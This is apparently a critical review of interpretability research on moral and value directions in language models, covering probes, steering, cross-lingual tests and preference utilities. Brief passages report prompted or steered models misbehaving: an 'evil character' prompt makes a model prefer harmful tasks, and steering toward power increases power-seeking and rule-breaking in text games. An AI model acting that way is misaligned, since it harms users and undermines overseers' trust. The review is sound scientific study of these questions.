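Xu and colleagues argued that if the probes had learned surface cues, they would have transferred equally well everywhere, but this is true only if all the data sets contain the same cues. Suppose one data set describes every wrong act with "refused", while a second describes half of its wrong acts with "refused" and the other half with "ignored". Acceptable acts contain neither word. A detector trained on the first data set catches half of the wrong acts in the second and is 75 percent accurate there, while a detector trained on the second is 100 percent accurate on the first. Transfer is uneven even though neither detector has learned anything about ethics.

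The benchmark's sections could easily differ in these ways because the team wrote a separate prompt template for each. One template asked whether a scenario should occur, for example, and another asked whether it was just.

The tasks also differ between sections. In the virtue section, the task is to judge whether a behaviour reflects a trait. If a man lies and the trait is dishonesty, the correct answer is yes, although his behaviour is bad. In the utilitarianism section, the task is to pick the preferable of two situations, which appear in random order. Even a perfect direction for good and bad would fail on these tasks, so uneven transfer doesn't rule out a single moral dimension either.

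The different tasks also make the conflict score hard to interpret. The utilitarianism probe learned to detect whether the more pleasant situation came first. A deontology prompt contains no such comparison, so the probe's output for it has no obvious utilitarian meaning. The team's steering test suggests a similar problem, since adding the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred answer A or B but did not make its answers more accurate.

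### Training on three constructions and testing on a fourth

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a probe trained on some ways of making an act right or wrong would work on another, rather than rephrasing one set of texts. The test used the 200 sentence pairs introduced in the previous section, in which the act stays the same and the context changes. The pairs are divided equally among four constructions. The two sentences in a pair share at least 60 percent of their content words, and neither contains any of 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder" or "stole".

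| What varies | Example | Accuracy from word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Inviting a colleague to lunch so that she feels welcome / unwelcome | 64% |
| Target | Giving the last loaf to a hungry / wealthy stranger | 59% |
| Consequence | Keeping savings to provide for / deprive one's children | 61% |
| Role | A judge accepting a gift to free an innocent / guilty prisoner | 57% |

In the finished OLMo-2 1B model, probes trained on three constructions averaged 84.8 percent accuracy on the fourth, ranging from 80 to 91 percent. A word-count classifier scored 59.8 percent on the same task. When training and test pairs came from the same constructions, accuracy at the best layer was 85.8 percent, so testing on a new construction lowered accuracy by only about one point. Within each construction, the probes beat word counts by 20 to 28 points.

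The ability appeared early in training. Transfer accuracy was 55 percent in the untrained model, 67 percent after 2,000 steps, 78 percent after 5,000 and about 82 percent after 9,000. It was 83 percent after 36,000 steps, and the finished model, trained on about 29 times as much text, did only slightly better. The moral contrast was easiest to decode in the middle of the network, in layers 8 to 10 of 16 during early training and in layer 7 at the end. This suggests that the probe uses some information that isn't in the stored word vectors, since otherwise we would expect the first layers to do as well.

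This is the best evidence so far that a moral direction can reflect more than particular words. However, the stored vectors for "welcome", "safe" and "innocent" may share a general positivity that those for "unwelcome", "hurt" and "guilty" lack, and a probe could transfer by detecting it. Here too, averages of stored word vectors would be a stricter baseline than word counts.

The pairs about targets count against the positivity explanation. Hunger is unpleasant and wealth is pleasant, yet giving bread to the hungry stranger is the moral option. A probe that detected only pleasant words should get such pairs backwards, but accuracy was at least 80 percent for every held-out construction. However, Reblitz-Richardson counted consistently reversed answers as correct when scoring the word-count classifier, and doesn't say whether the same rule applied to the probes. If it did, a probe that ranked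 these pairs backwards would have appeared to succeed. "Hungry" may also be common in stories about kindness, in which case a probe could rank these pairs correctly from that association alone.

The pairs about roles are less demanding than Reblitz-Richardson suggests. The paper describes them as having the same components on both sides, but the published examples swap "innocent" for "guilty" and "protect" for "expose". If each pair had used the same words in a different order, word counts would have done no better than guessing. Some labels are also debatable. For example, a judge who accepts a gift to free a prisoner has arguably taken a bribe, whether or not the prisoner is innocent.

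All of these results come from one small model and English sentences. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the transfer test is stricter than the usual controls but leaves paraphrases for future work. A paraphrase test would be worth running here, since it exposed the problem with the ETHICS probes.

### Replacing the most distinctive words

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, used longer texts and many more concepts. They had two language models write about two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, including loyalty and betrayal, compassion and cruelty, and several of Schwartz's values. Each pair of stories starts from the same situation and develops it in opposite ways. A concept's direction is the difference in means between its two sets of stories.

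The two sides used very different words. "Sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. The team used AUROC to measure how well such differences separate the two sides. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen story from one side scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores based only on words and two-word phrases had a median AUROC of 0.986 over all concepts. Directions computed from hidden states had medians of 0.985 to 0.997 with 128 stories per side. The two tests used different samples, but they suggest that, for a typical concept, sorting new stories correctly is not evidence that a direction captures anything beyond vocabulary.

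The team tested how much the directions for ten concepts depended on distinctive words. For each concept, they replaced every occurrence of the 30 words most characteristic of each side with nouns such as "thing", "place" or "matter". They then ran the altered stories through Qwen3 8B and recomputed the direction. As a control, they replaced 60 other words. The table gives the results for layer 21, starting with the direction that changed most.

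| Concept | Cosine with original after replacing distinctive words | Cosine after replacing other words | AUROC from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian thinking | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-care | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AI as co-author | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Checking units in calculations | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
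| Empathy for the vulnerable | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Excessive validation | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Eight of the ten directions barely changed. Scherbakov and colleagues take this to suggest that the directions capture concepts and not just characteristic vocabulary. The results make it unlikely that a handful of words produces most of these directions. But a direction based purely on word choice is a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary, and removing 60 words can leave it nearly unchanged. Removing a part at right angles to the rest that made up 8 percent of the direction's squared length would give a cosine of 0.96.

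Scherbakov and colleagues don't report how well words alone separate the stories after the replacement. If the word-only AUROC for legalism was still close to 1, the stories still contained many lexical cues, and the test provides little evidence about the concept. If it fell to near 0.5 and the direction stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for conceptual content. Self-preservation is the most favourable case, because words alone separated its stories poorly even before the replacement.

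The directions for utilitarian thinking (cosine 0.78, a turn of about 39 degrees) and universalism, one of Schwartz's ten values (cosine 0.91, about 24 degrees), changed most. The direction for empathy for the vulnerable, which resembles the care foundation, turned by only 14 degrees. Ten concepts are too few to show whether abstract values depend more on their vocabulary than other values do.

Directions were also less reproducible when the two sides of a concept used more similar words. The correlation between dissimilarity of vocabulary and agreement between directions from separate sets of stories was 0.59 to 0.65. Loyalty against betrayal, egoism against altruism, and truthfulness against lying were all among the least reproducible 5 percent in three models. This pattern would be expected if words supplied much of the signal. It could also arise if the stories for these concepts differ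 less in every respect, which would weaken the signal from both the words and the concept.

Near the first layer of Qwen3 8B, a single token's projection onto the direction correlated at 0.36 with whether the current word was typical of one side or the other. By layer 22, it correlated at 0.44 with the preceding words instead, and punctuation marks gave a clearer signal than content words. The middle-layer direction therefore reflects more than the current word, but a running tally of earlier words would produce the same pattern as an understanding of the story so far. In real conversations and web pages, the direction for admitting an error often responded most strongly near apologies and admissions.

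### Translating the texts

Translation replaces every word, so a classifier based on English word counts cannot sort Chinese sentences. Scherbakov and colleagues computed each direction from four of their five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German) and tested it on the fifth. The median AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999 in three models, and the direction's median cosine similarity with one computed from the fifth language alone was about 0.95. In Qwen3 8B, the differences between paired stories were shifted in Mandarin relative to the other languages. This shift was partly the same for different concepts, and it was small compared with the directions themselves.

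In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the moral foundations transferred less reliably between English and Chinese. They wrote sentence pairs for the virtue and vice of each of five foundations and trained separate probes for each language on hidden states of Llama-3.1. Each probe had to distinguish one of these ten concepts from the other nine, which is harder than distinguishing moral from neutral text.

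Chinese probes did better on English sentences than English probes did on Chinese ones for care, by 28 percentage points, and for betrayals of loyalty, by 29. English probes transferred better for sanctity as a virtue, by 30 points, and for respect for authority, by 22. Violations of sanctity transferred well in both directions. Loyalty as a virtue, defiance of authority and violations of fairness transferred about equally in both directions, but poorly. The poor transfer for several concepts does not fit well with Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the model has abstract moral representations that do not depend on language.

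They attribute the gaps to culture. The Chinese representation of care, for instance, may include the broad Confucian ideal of benevolence, *ren*, and so cover English care without being covered by it. Different cut-offs could have the same effect. Suppose one direction represents care in both languages. English sentences about care project to 2 and others to 0, so the English probe uses a cut-off of 1. Chinese sentences about care project to 0.9 and others to 0.1, so the Chinese probe uses 0.5. Every Chinese sentence then falls below the English probe's cut-off, so that probe is right half the time if the two kinds are equally common. The Chinese probe classifies every English sentence correctly. The gap is 50 points even though the two languages share the same direction. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off and would be perfect both ways, which may partly explain why Scherbakov and colleagues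 found much better transfer.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) had already found uneven transfer in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, which studied seven types of human values in 16 languages and three series of models. They found directions for value concepts in many languages, but the directions were inconsistent across languages, and transfer between languages with much and little training text was one-way. They attributed this to the imbalance in training text. An imbalance alone can't easily explain the results for English and Chinese, because the language that transferred better depended on the foundation.

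Word meaning could explain even perfect transfer. If a multilingual model gives "betrayed" and its Chinese translation similar vectors, a weighted sum of English word vectors will also work on Chinese sentences. Some of the directions that Scherbakov and colleagues computed are consistent with this explanation. When they compared the cooperation direction with the output word vectors of Qwen3 8B, the best matches included a Korean word for "together" and a Japanese word for "mutually", although the stories contained neither language. Of the 1,036 directions, 376 matched at least one token in a script absent from the stories. Translation therefore removes a word's spelling but not necessarily its vector's contribution to the direction.

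Parallel templates weaken the test further. In the pairs by Hu and colleagues, a neutral opening leads to an ending that contains a keyword from a moral dictionary. In one example, set at an animal shelter, the narrator expresses either compassion or apathy. The Chinese sentences follow the same plan with keywords from a Chinese dictionary, so the value word has a close counterpart in the other language and appears in a similar place. The multilingual stories have the advantage of not being translations of one another, but the same short English description defined each concept in all five languages.

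Idioms would make a stricter test. The German *jemanden im Stich lassen* means to abandon someone who needs you, but word for word it is closer to "leave someone in the stitch". The phrase should score high on a direction learned from English sentences with "abandoned" if that direction tracks abandonment, but probably lower if it tracks the meanings of individual words.

### Can the results be reconciled?

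The ETHICS probes did badly on paraphrases, while other directions worked on new constructions, altered vocabulary and new languages. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the model in the construction test had one billion parameters and every model tested on ETHICS had at least four billion.

Variety in the training texts is a better explanation. Training does not penalize a probe for relying on a cue that always accompanies the label. Each ETHICS probe learned from one section of a benchmark with one prompt template. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three constructions at a time, and Scherbakov and colleagues used ten genres, five languages and two story-writing models. If this explanation is right, probes trained on several phrasings of each ETHICS scenario should give more consistent predictions on new phrasings.

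Variety in the stories did not entirely remove the influence of the model that wrote them. When Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from one writing model's stories and tested them on the other's, the median AUROC was still at least 0.993. But the directions from the two models' stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87, lower than for a held-out genre (0.92) or language (0.95). Changing the writing model can therefore turn a direction by about 30 degrees with almost no loss in AUROC, and this rotation could affect the angles between values.

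Some of the disagreement may come from the values themselves. Loyalty transferred poorly from English to Chinese as both a virtue and a vice, and its direction was among the least reproducible in the multilingual stories. Utilitarian thinking had the least accurate ETHICS probe, and its direction changed the most when its distinctive words were replaced. But the studies used different definitions of the values and different models, so their results can't separate the effect of the value from that of the texts.

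None of these studies establishes that a direction for loyalty, as opposed to one for good and bad, works independently of vocabulary. The compositional pairs control vocabulary best, but they test only whether an act is moral or immoral, not which value it involves. The studies of particular values use either stories that can usually be told apart by their words alone or sentences built around moral keywords. Reblitz-Richardson describes compositional pairs for each moral foundation as a natural next step. A pair for loyalty might read "He told the reporter about the club's debts because the members had asked him to" and "He told the reporter about the club's debts because a rival club had paid him to".

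## Does the direction show what the model does or values?

A loyalty direction could pass every test of rewording and translation even if the model never uses it. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden states without changing the text.

### What an intervention adds

If a researcher shifts a hidden state along the loyalty direction and the answer to the same prompt changes, the shift must have caused the change. Steering therefore shows that a direction can influence the output, which a probe cannot show. Directional ablation removes the hidden state's component along the direction to test whether the output depends on it.

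Even if adding a direction changes the model's answer, that doesn't prove the model normally uses the direction. Suppose loyal texts are at (3, 0) and neutral ones at (1, 0), and the model's answer depends only on the second coordinate. The true difference lies along the first coordinate, but noise in a small sample tilts the estimated direction to (0.98, 0.2). Projections onto this direction still separate the texts, at 2.94 for loyal and 0.98 for neutral. Adding ten units of it raises the second coordinate by 2, which may be enough to change the answer. The direction can therefore both detect loyalty and steer the answer, even though a text's loyalty doesn't affect the answer in normal use.

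Ablation reduces this problem because it can only remove what is already there. In the example, it moves the second coordinate of a loyal text by about 0.6 instead of 2. But ablating a direction may change nothing if the model also stores the same information along another direction. If the answer does change, that may be because the hidden state no longer resembles any that the model normally produces. For the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary ablation had no reliable effect and only reversal did.

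A stricter test is to swap in projections that the model itself produces. A researcher could run the two stories about the barn, take the projection onto the betrayal direction from the story in which the man is hiding, and insert it into the story in which he is injured. If the model then condemned the woman, and the opposite swap made it excuse her, the direction would carry the difference between the stories without artificial amplification.

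Research on value directions has mostly used steering, so its controls are important. Steering with a value direction should have more effect than steering with a random direction of the same length, and it should leave unrelated abilities intact. Even a direction that meets both conditions may not resemble the model's own representation of the value. The directions optimised for steering, for example, failed to reproduce the Schwartz circle.

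### Five foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues combined probing and steering in base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from a published set of moral vignettes and had a language model write more in the same style, giving over 200 short sentences for each of five moral foundations. One sentence describes a teenager laughing at somebody fumbling with groceries. A sixth set described breaches of social convention. Each foundation's direction was the difference between the mean last-token hidden state of its sentences and that of the sixth set.

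Yu and colleagues then projected Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation onto these directions. The test is demanding because the posts are ordinary writing, whereas the vignettes are single sentences of about 13 words. For all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation scored higher than the comparison posts at the best layer. They conclude that models develop separate directions for the five foundations by learning to predict text.

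The separation was weak, however. Measured as the average distance between the two sets of projections, in units of the spread within each set, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If both sets are bell-shaped with the same spread, these distances correspond to AUROCs of about 0.55 and 0.69. So even in the clearest case, sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, a post about sanctity would rank above a comparison post only about 69 times in 100. The directions capture something that carries over to natural text, but they would label individual posts poorly.

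These figures are also somewhat inflated, because the team chose the layer with the greatest separation on the same Reddit posts, considering only layers where the foundation's posts scored higher. A direction unrelated to morality would meet that condition at about half of the layers. In the base versions of Llama-3.1, the foundation's posts scored lower at 33 percent of layers in the 8B model and 25 percent in the 70B model.

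The foundations can be distinct from social convention without being distinct from each other. When Yu and colleagues compared them, loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 apart in every model, even at the best layer. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and sanctity was usually far from the rest. Yu and colleagues rightly note that this pattern doesn't match the theory's individualizing and binding categories. The pattern also weakens their claim that models separate morality into "irreducible" dimensions, since two of the five, loyalty and authority, nearly coincide.

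Instruction tuning had different effects in different families. The separation for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the separation for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations became less distinct, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. In both Llama models, instruction tuning cut the share of reversed layers to 3 or 4 percent.

The increases in separation after tuning are more convincing than the decreases. Yu and colleagues compared each pair of models at the base model's best layer, where chance probably inflated the base model's score but not the tuned model's. Some decline would therefore appear even if tuning had no effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen2.5 models declined less and their tuned versions usually had lower or similar separation at their own best layers too.

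### Pushing a questionnaire score

To steer the model, Yu and colleagues added a foundation's direction to the last token's hidden state at one layer, just before the model answered a questionnaire item on a scale from 1 to 5. They used seven strengths, from −20 to +20 percent of the hidden state's usual length. They scored each item without having the model generate text, by averaging the five ratings weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

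In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, a search through all the layers found at least one where the score changed almost linearly with the strength of the push, by the team's standard. This linearity is weak evidence, because any smooth function responds almost linearly to small changes in its input. It would help to know how often a random direction passes the same search.

The size of the shifts varies widely between models. Based on the slopes that Yu and colleagues report, the strongest push would raise the score by about 0.08 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.28 in the tuned version, compared with 0.03 and 0.52 for Mistral-7B. In the Qwen models, the base versions were instead two to four times as responsive as the tuned ones. A shift of 0.03 points on a five-point scale can make no practical difference even if the effect is perfectly linear.

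Both exceptions came from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, which suggests a problem with the measurement. On a general knowledge test scored the same way, from the probabilities of the answer tokens, this model got 26 percent right, where guessing would give 25. Its base version got 76 percent. The next-token probabilities evidently didn't capture the tuned model's answers, perhaps because it would normally write something else first. Its questionnaire scores are therefore hard to interpret, including those that passed.

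Yu and colleagues also steered with sparse autoencoder features. For each foundation, they added together the ten features whose directions were closest to the foundation's direction. In four models, this combined direction changed the score more than the original one in 17 of 20 cases. The result suggests that a few components can produce the effect, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the team chose the features for their similarity to the direction they were testing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with the features also lowered the knowledge test score by up to 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the original direction.

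The features' meanings don't always fit their labels either. Some features labelled as care respond to descriptions of suffering, which fits the label. But one labelled as authority responds to mentions of assistants and job titles, and one labelled as fairness responds to the quality of medical studies. Steering a model along a sum of such features might make it more attentive to institutions without making it more respectful of authority.

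### Do the effects reach other values?

If steering changes a model's moral outlook and not just its answers to one questionnaire, it should also affect related attitudes. Yu and colleagues tested this by steering along the direction from authority to care. They expected this to raise scores for universalism and benevolence on a Schwartz questionnaire, to lower scores for tradition and conformity, and to make the model describe itself as more liberal.

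The Schwartz scores moved in the expected direction in 76 percent of 84 cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. But the 84 cases are six outcomes in each of 14 models, and one outcome is the average of universalism and benevolence. Counting models is more informative. Most of the six outcomes moved as predicted in ten of the models, and none did in the base version of Mistral-7B. A case counted as correct however small the change, and the smallest slope that counted was 0.001.

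Political ideology moved as predicted in only four models. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because a single question is noisy and instruction tuning discourages models from taking political positions. Instruction tuning can't explain the results for the two Llama base models, whose self-ratings became slightly more conservative when the team pushed them towards care. The evidence therefore supports some transfer to Schwartz values in many models, but not the link between foundations and ideology that Yu and colleagues claim in the main text to recover.

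### A changed judgement or a changed number?

Suppose steering raises a model's score on loyalty questions from 3.2 to 3.7. The model may now give loyalty more weight. But steering may instead have made the topic of loyalty more prominent, so that any question about it gets a stronger response. Or it may have directly raised the probability of the token "5", since Yu and colleagues add the direction at the position where the model chooses a number.

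A general preference for high numbers doesn't explain all the results. After subtracting each model's average rating on the Schwartz questionnaire, the team found that universalism rose and conformity fell in many models. A push that raised all ratings equally would leave these adjusted scores unchanged. However, the conformity questions share vocabulary with the authority vignettes, and the benevolence questions with the care vignettes, so a push that acts on this vocabulary could produce the same pattern.

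Items with reversed meaning would distinguish between some of these explanations. Someone who comes to value loyalty more should agree more with "I would stand by a friend in trouble" and less with "Friends in trouble should look after themselves", whereas a push towards the topic of loyalty could raise agreement with both. The barn stories allow a similar test of judgement. A model that values loyalty more should condemn the woman more strongly when she betrays a man in hiding, but not when she fetches help for an injured man.

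A similar problem arises in free writing. A steered model may fill its answer with words such as "achievement" and "goals", and a second model that grades the answer may score it higher for those words even if the advice is the same. To avoid this, the grader would need to see the recommendation without its original wording.

### Values with and without a request

Models express values whether or not someone asks them to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares the directions for prompted and unprompted expression, using ten Schwartz values. The team collected 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations and had models answer them twice, once with no special instruction and once after a prompt to prioritise a particular value. A language model judged which answers expressed the value. For each condition, the team computed the difference in means between answers that expressed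 the value and answers that didn't.

So each value has an unprompted and a prompted direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two directions for the same value had positive cosine similarity. To see what each contributed alone, the team removed the part of each direction that lay along the other and steered the model with what was left. The table shows the average increases in value scores across ten values and five languages.

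| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Written answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept 73 percent of its effect and the unprompted one only 27 percent. The team concludes that prompting adds something the unprompted direction lacks. In the written answers, though, both directions kept about half of their effect. What prompting adds therefore seems to matter mainly when the model has to place itself on a scale, and it may reflect how the model answers questionnaires more than what it values.

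Part of what the prompted directions add is a tendency to follow instructions. When the team subtracted each unprompted direction from its prompted counterpart, the average cosine between the ten differences was 0.476, so nearly half of each difference was common to all the values. Steering along the average difference also made models follow instructions unrelated to values. This is roughly what one would expect, because every answer in the prompted condition followed a request to express the value. Comparing answers that expressed the value with answers that didn't therefore also meant comparing answers that obeyed the prompt with answers that ignored it.

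*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* treats the unprompted direction as a sign of values the model acquired in training. But whether an answer expresses benevolence depends heavily on the question. A question about how to comfort a grieving colleague will get a benevolent answer more often than one about spreadsheets. The unprompted direction may therefore partly represent the topics that tend to elicit a value, even when the set of questions is large and varied.

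Steering with the two kinds of direction also produces different words. When the model was steered towards achievement, common words in the answers included "work" and "project" with the unprompted direction, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. The latter are close to the wording of the instruction. The unprompted answers were slightly more varied, with 36.2 percent of their two-word sequences distinct, against 34.2 percent for the prompted answers. Without the overlap, the figures were 40.2 and 20.3 percent. A value direction obtained by instructing a model to act out the value is therefore likely to produce more of the value's standard vocabulary.

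### The circle in the shared part

For each value, the team also found a shared axis, the one closest to both of the value's directions. If the two directions are equally long, this axis runs halfway between them, and a second axis at right angles to it captures their difference. In a principal component analysis of the ten shared axes, the first two components explained 72.5 percent of the variance. For ten unrelated directions in so many dimensions, the figure would be about 22 percent, so the shared axes have some common structure.

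Two strong components don't show that the values form a circle, since the values could also form a few clumps in a plane. The team therefore rotated and scaled the ten points to fit Schwartz's arrangement. At the level of his four broad groups of values, such as openness to change and conservation, the fit had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. If the team fitted four group averages to the corners of a square, this result is only somewhat above chance, because four random points in a plane would reach 0.5 on average.

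The finer comparison is better evidence. Ten random points would average only about 0.17, and the team reports that the ten values fit the circle significantly better than random arrangements do. The axes of difference didn't form the circle, so the arrangement seems to come from what the unprompted and prompted directions share rather than from obedience or style. However, answers that express several neighbouring values at once could also produce it.

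### From representing a value to holding it

All these directions come from texts that describe or express values, but whether a model holds a value depends on how much priority that value has in its choices.

The angle between two value directions doesn't show which value a model prioritizes. Two models could have the same directions for loyalty and honesty, with a cosine of −0.3, while one always advises a user to protect a friend who has stolen from a charity and the other always advises reporting him. At most, the cosine might show that both models treat loyalty and honesty as somewhat opposed. The length of a vector doesn't show priority either, because the length of a difference in means reflects how much the two sets of texts differ.

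Steering comes closer to measuring a model's priorities because it can change the model's choices. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* tests this in text-based games where a player can gain power or break moral rules. Steering a model towards power increased both behaviours, and steering it towards benevolence reduced both. The directions can affect actions as well as opinions, but they still don't show how much weight the model gives to power without steering.

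For that, researchers have to observe choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

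P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76 percent of the time. When such numbers predict new choices well, the preferences are coherent.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

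A model could give perfectly coherent answers by ranking outcomes according to how pleasant they sound. Its preferences would never form a cycle, but the ranking might not influence anything else it did. The team describes its main method as measuring stated preferences, since the models pick an outcome in their answers but don't bring it about. Coherent answers are necessary for a stable set of priorities, but they aren't evidence that those priorities guide what the model does.

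Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put more weight on stability, defining a model's values as a latent, stable structure of preferences in its judgements across contexts. They asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and compared the answers with a survey of about 95,000 people. Each model's answers varied with wording but stayed near its own characteristic centre. Most models were further from every country than any two countries were from each other.

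This is good evidence of a stable way of answering surveys. It is weaker evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that models have a narrower range of values than people. The spread for a country comes from differences between people, while the spread for a model comes from asking the same model repeatedly. A single person who answered the survey many times would also look very uniform. Answers that are stable on average could still be unstable in hard cases, such as those where probes for different ethical theories disagreed.

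### A direction learned from choices

Another approach starts from a model's choices and looks for a direction that predicts them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included mathematics problems, creative writing and harmful requests. The team estimated a utility for each task and trained a linear probe to predict it from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

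In Gemma-3-27B, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the probe had seen no tasks on the same topic. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the figures were 0.94 and 0.87. The probe could have relied on descriptive features, because harmful requests use different words from mathematics problems. As a control, the team trained a similar probe on vectors from a separate embedding model, which receives the text but lacks the chatbot's preferences. This probe did worse in both cases.

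A change of character provides a better test, because the task can stay the same while the preference changes. The team compared Gemma's hidden states for harmful and harmless versions of the same tasks. The harmful versions scored 4.52 lower on average with no special prompt, but 1.15 higher when a prompt made the model play an evil character. With the embedding model, the harmful versions scored lower in both cases, but the difference shrank from 3.23 to 1.01. The wording of the conversation therefore accounts for some of the shift, but apparently not all of it.

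Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. The probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1 percent with the strongest negative steering to about 99 percent with the strongest positive steering. Random directions had no effect. A change in answer tokens is a less plausible explanation for this result than for a questionnaire score, because the team steered the task descriptions and tested the tasks in both orders.

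The steering result still doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction when it chooses. Steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe that generalised best read from layer 32, so preferences are easiest to change and to read at different layers. A separate experiment, which replaced hidden states with ones from other runs, found that the last token of the prompt plays an important part in the choice. This locates some of the relevant information but doesn't show that the choice depends on the direction.

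The direction also separated true from false statements, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and about 1.3 in Qwen, so it covers more than preferences between tasks. It may represent a general evaluation of what fits the current character and situation, which for the usual assistant includes accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness. Such a direction could influence many choices without representing any single value, such as loyalty or fairness.

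### Whose values would they be?

If the same direction supports an assistant's preference for harmless tasks and an evil character's preference for harmful ones, it isn't obvious which preference belongs to the model. The direction trained on the assistant's choices predicted the evil character's utilities only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. But the two characters' utilities had a correlation of −0.15, so the direction wasn't just predicting the assistant's preferences. Steering along it also changed the choices of all six prompted characters the team tested.

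One interpretation is that the network has a general mechanism for representing the current character's preferences, and the prompt determines what those preferences are. Telling the model that it adores cheese raised both its scores for tasks about cheese and its tendency to choose them. Similarly, an actor who plays a miser convincingly must keep track of what the miser would want, even if he is generous himself.

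The comparison to an actor is limited, because an actor has his own preferences outside the role, while Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of underlying preferences that persist across all of a model's characters. On that evidence, it is safer to attribute values to a model in a particular role, usually its default assistant role, than to the network as a whole. Someone who thinks a value must persist despite a one-line instruction to the contrary could reasonably deny that such a model holds values at all.

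Methods based on training also have trouble separating a preference from obedience. *Geometry of Values* fine-tuned small models on dilemmas between honesty, justice and autonomy, then took the resulting change in weights and removed the part associated with following instructions in general. The remainder could still reverse a model's stance. This shows that the preference can be partly separated from instruction-following, but it was a preference the researchers had trained into the models.

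### When geometry and choices disagree

A model might have a loyalty direction that works across wordings and languages, yet always advise reporting a friend who stole from a charity. The simplest explanation is that it understands loyalty but gives it little weight. The direction and the choices measure different things, so neither is misleading.

The opposite mismatch, in which a model protects friends in case after case but researchers find no loyalty direction, is harder to explain. The model may represent loyalty as a region or along several directions, or the researchers' texts may have been too narrow. The model might also be following a cruder rule that happens to favour friends, such as never recommending that users contact the authorities. Researchers could distinguish that rule from loyalty by testing cases in which loyalty requires calling the police.

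A model's answers sometimes conflict with its actions. It might rate benevolence highly on a questionnaire and then, in a game, take money from weaker players. A direction that predicts the questionnaire answers but not the moves would then represent the model's description of itself as benevolent. If the direction predicted both, the model might represent the move as unkind but make it anyway because the prompt included an instruction to win. Removing that instruction would help show whether it had outweighed benevolence or whether benevolence had no effect on the model's choices.
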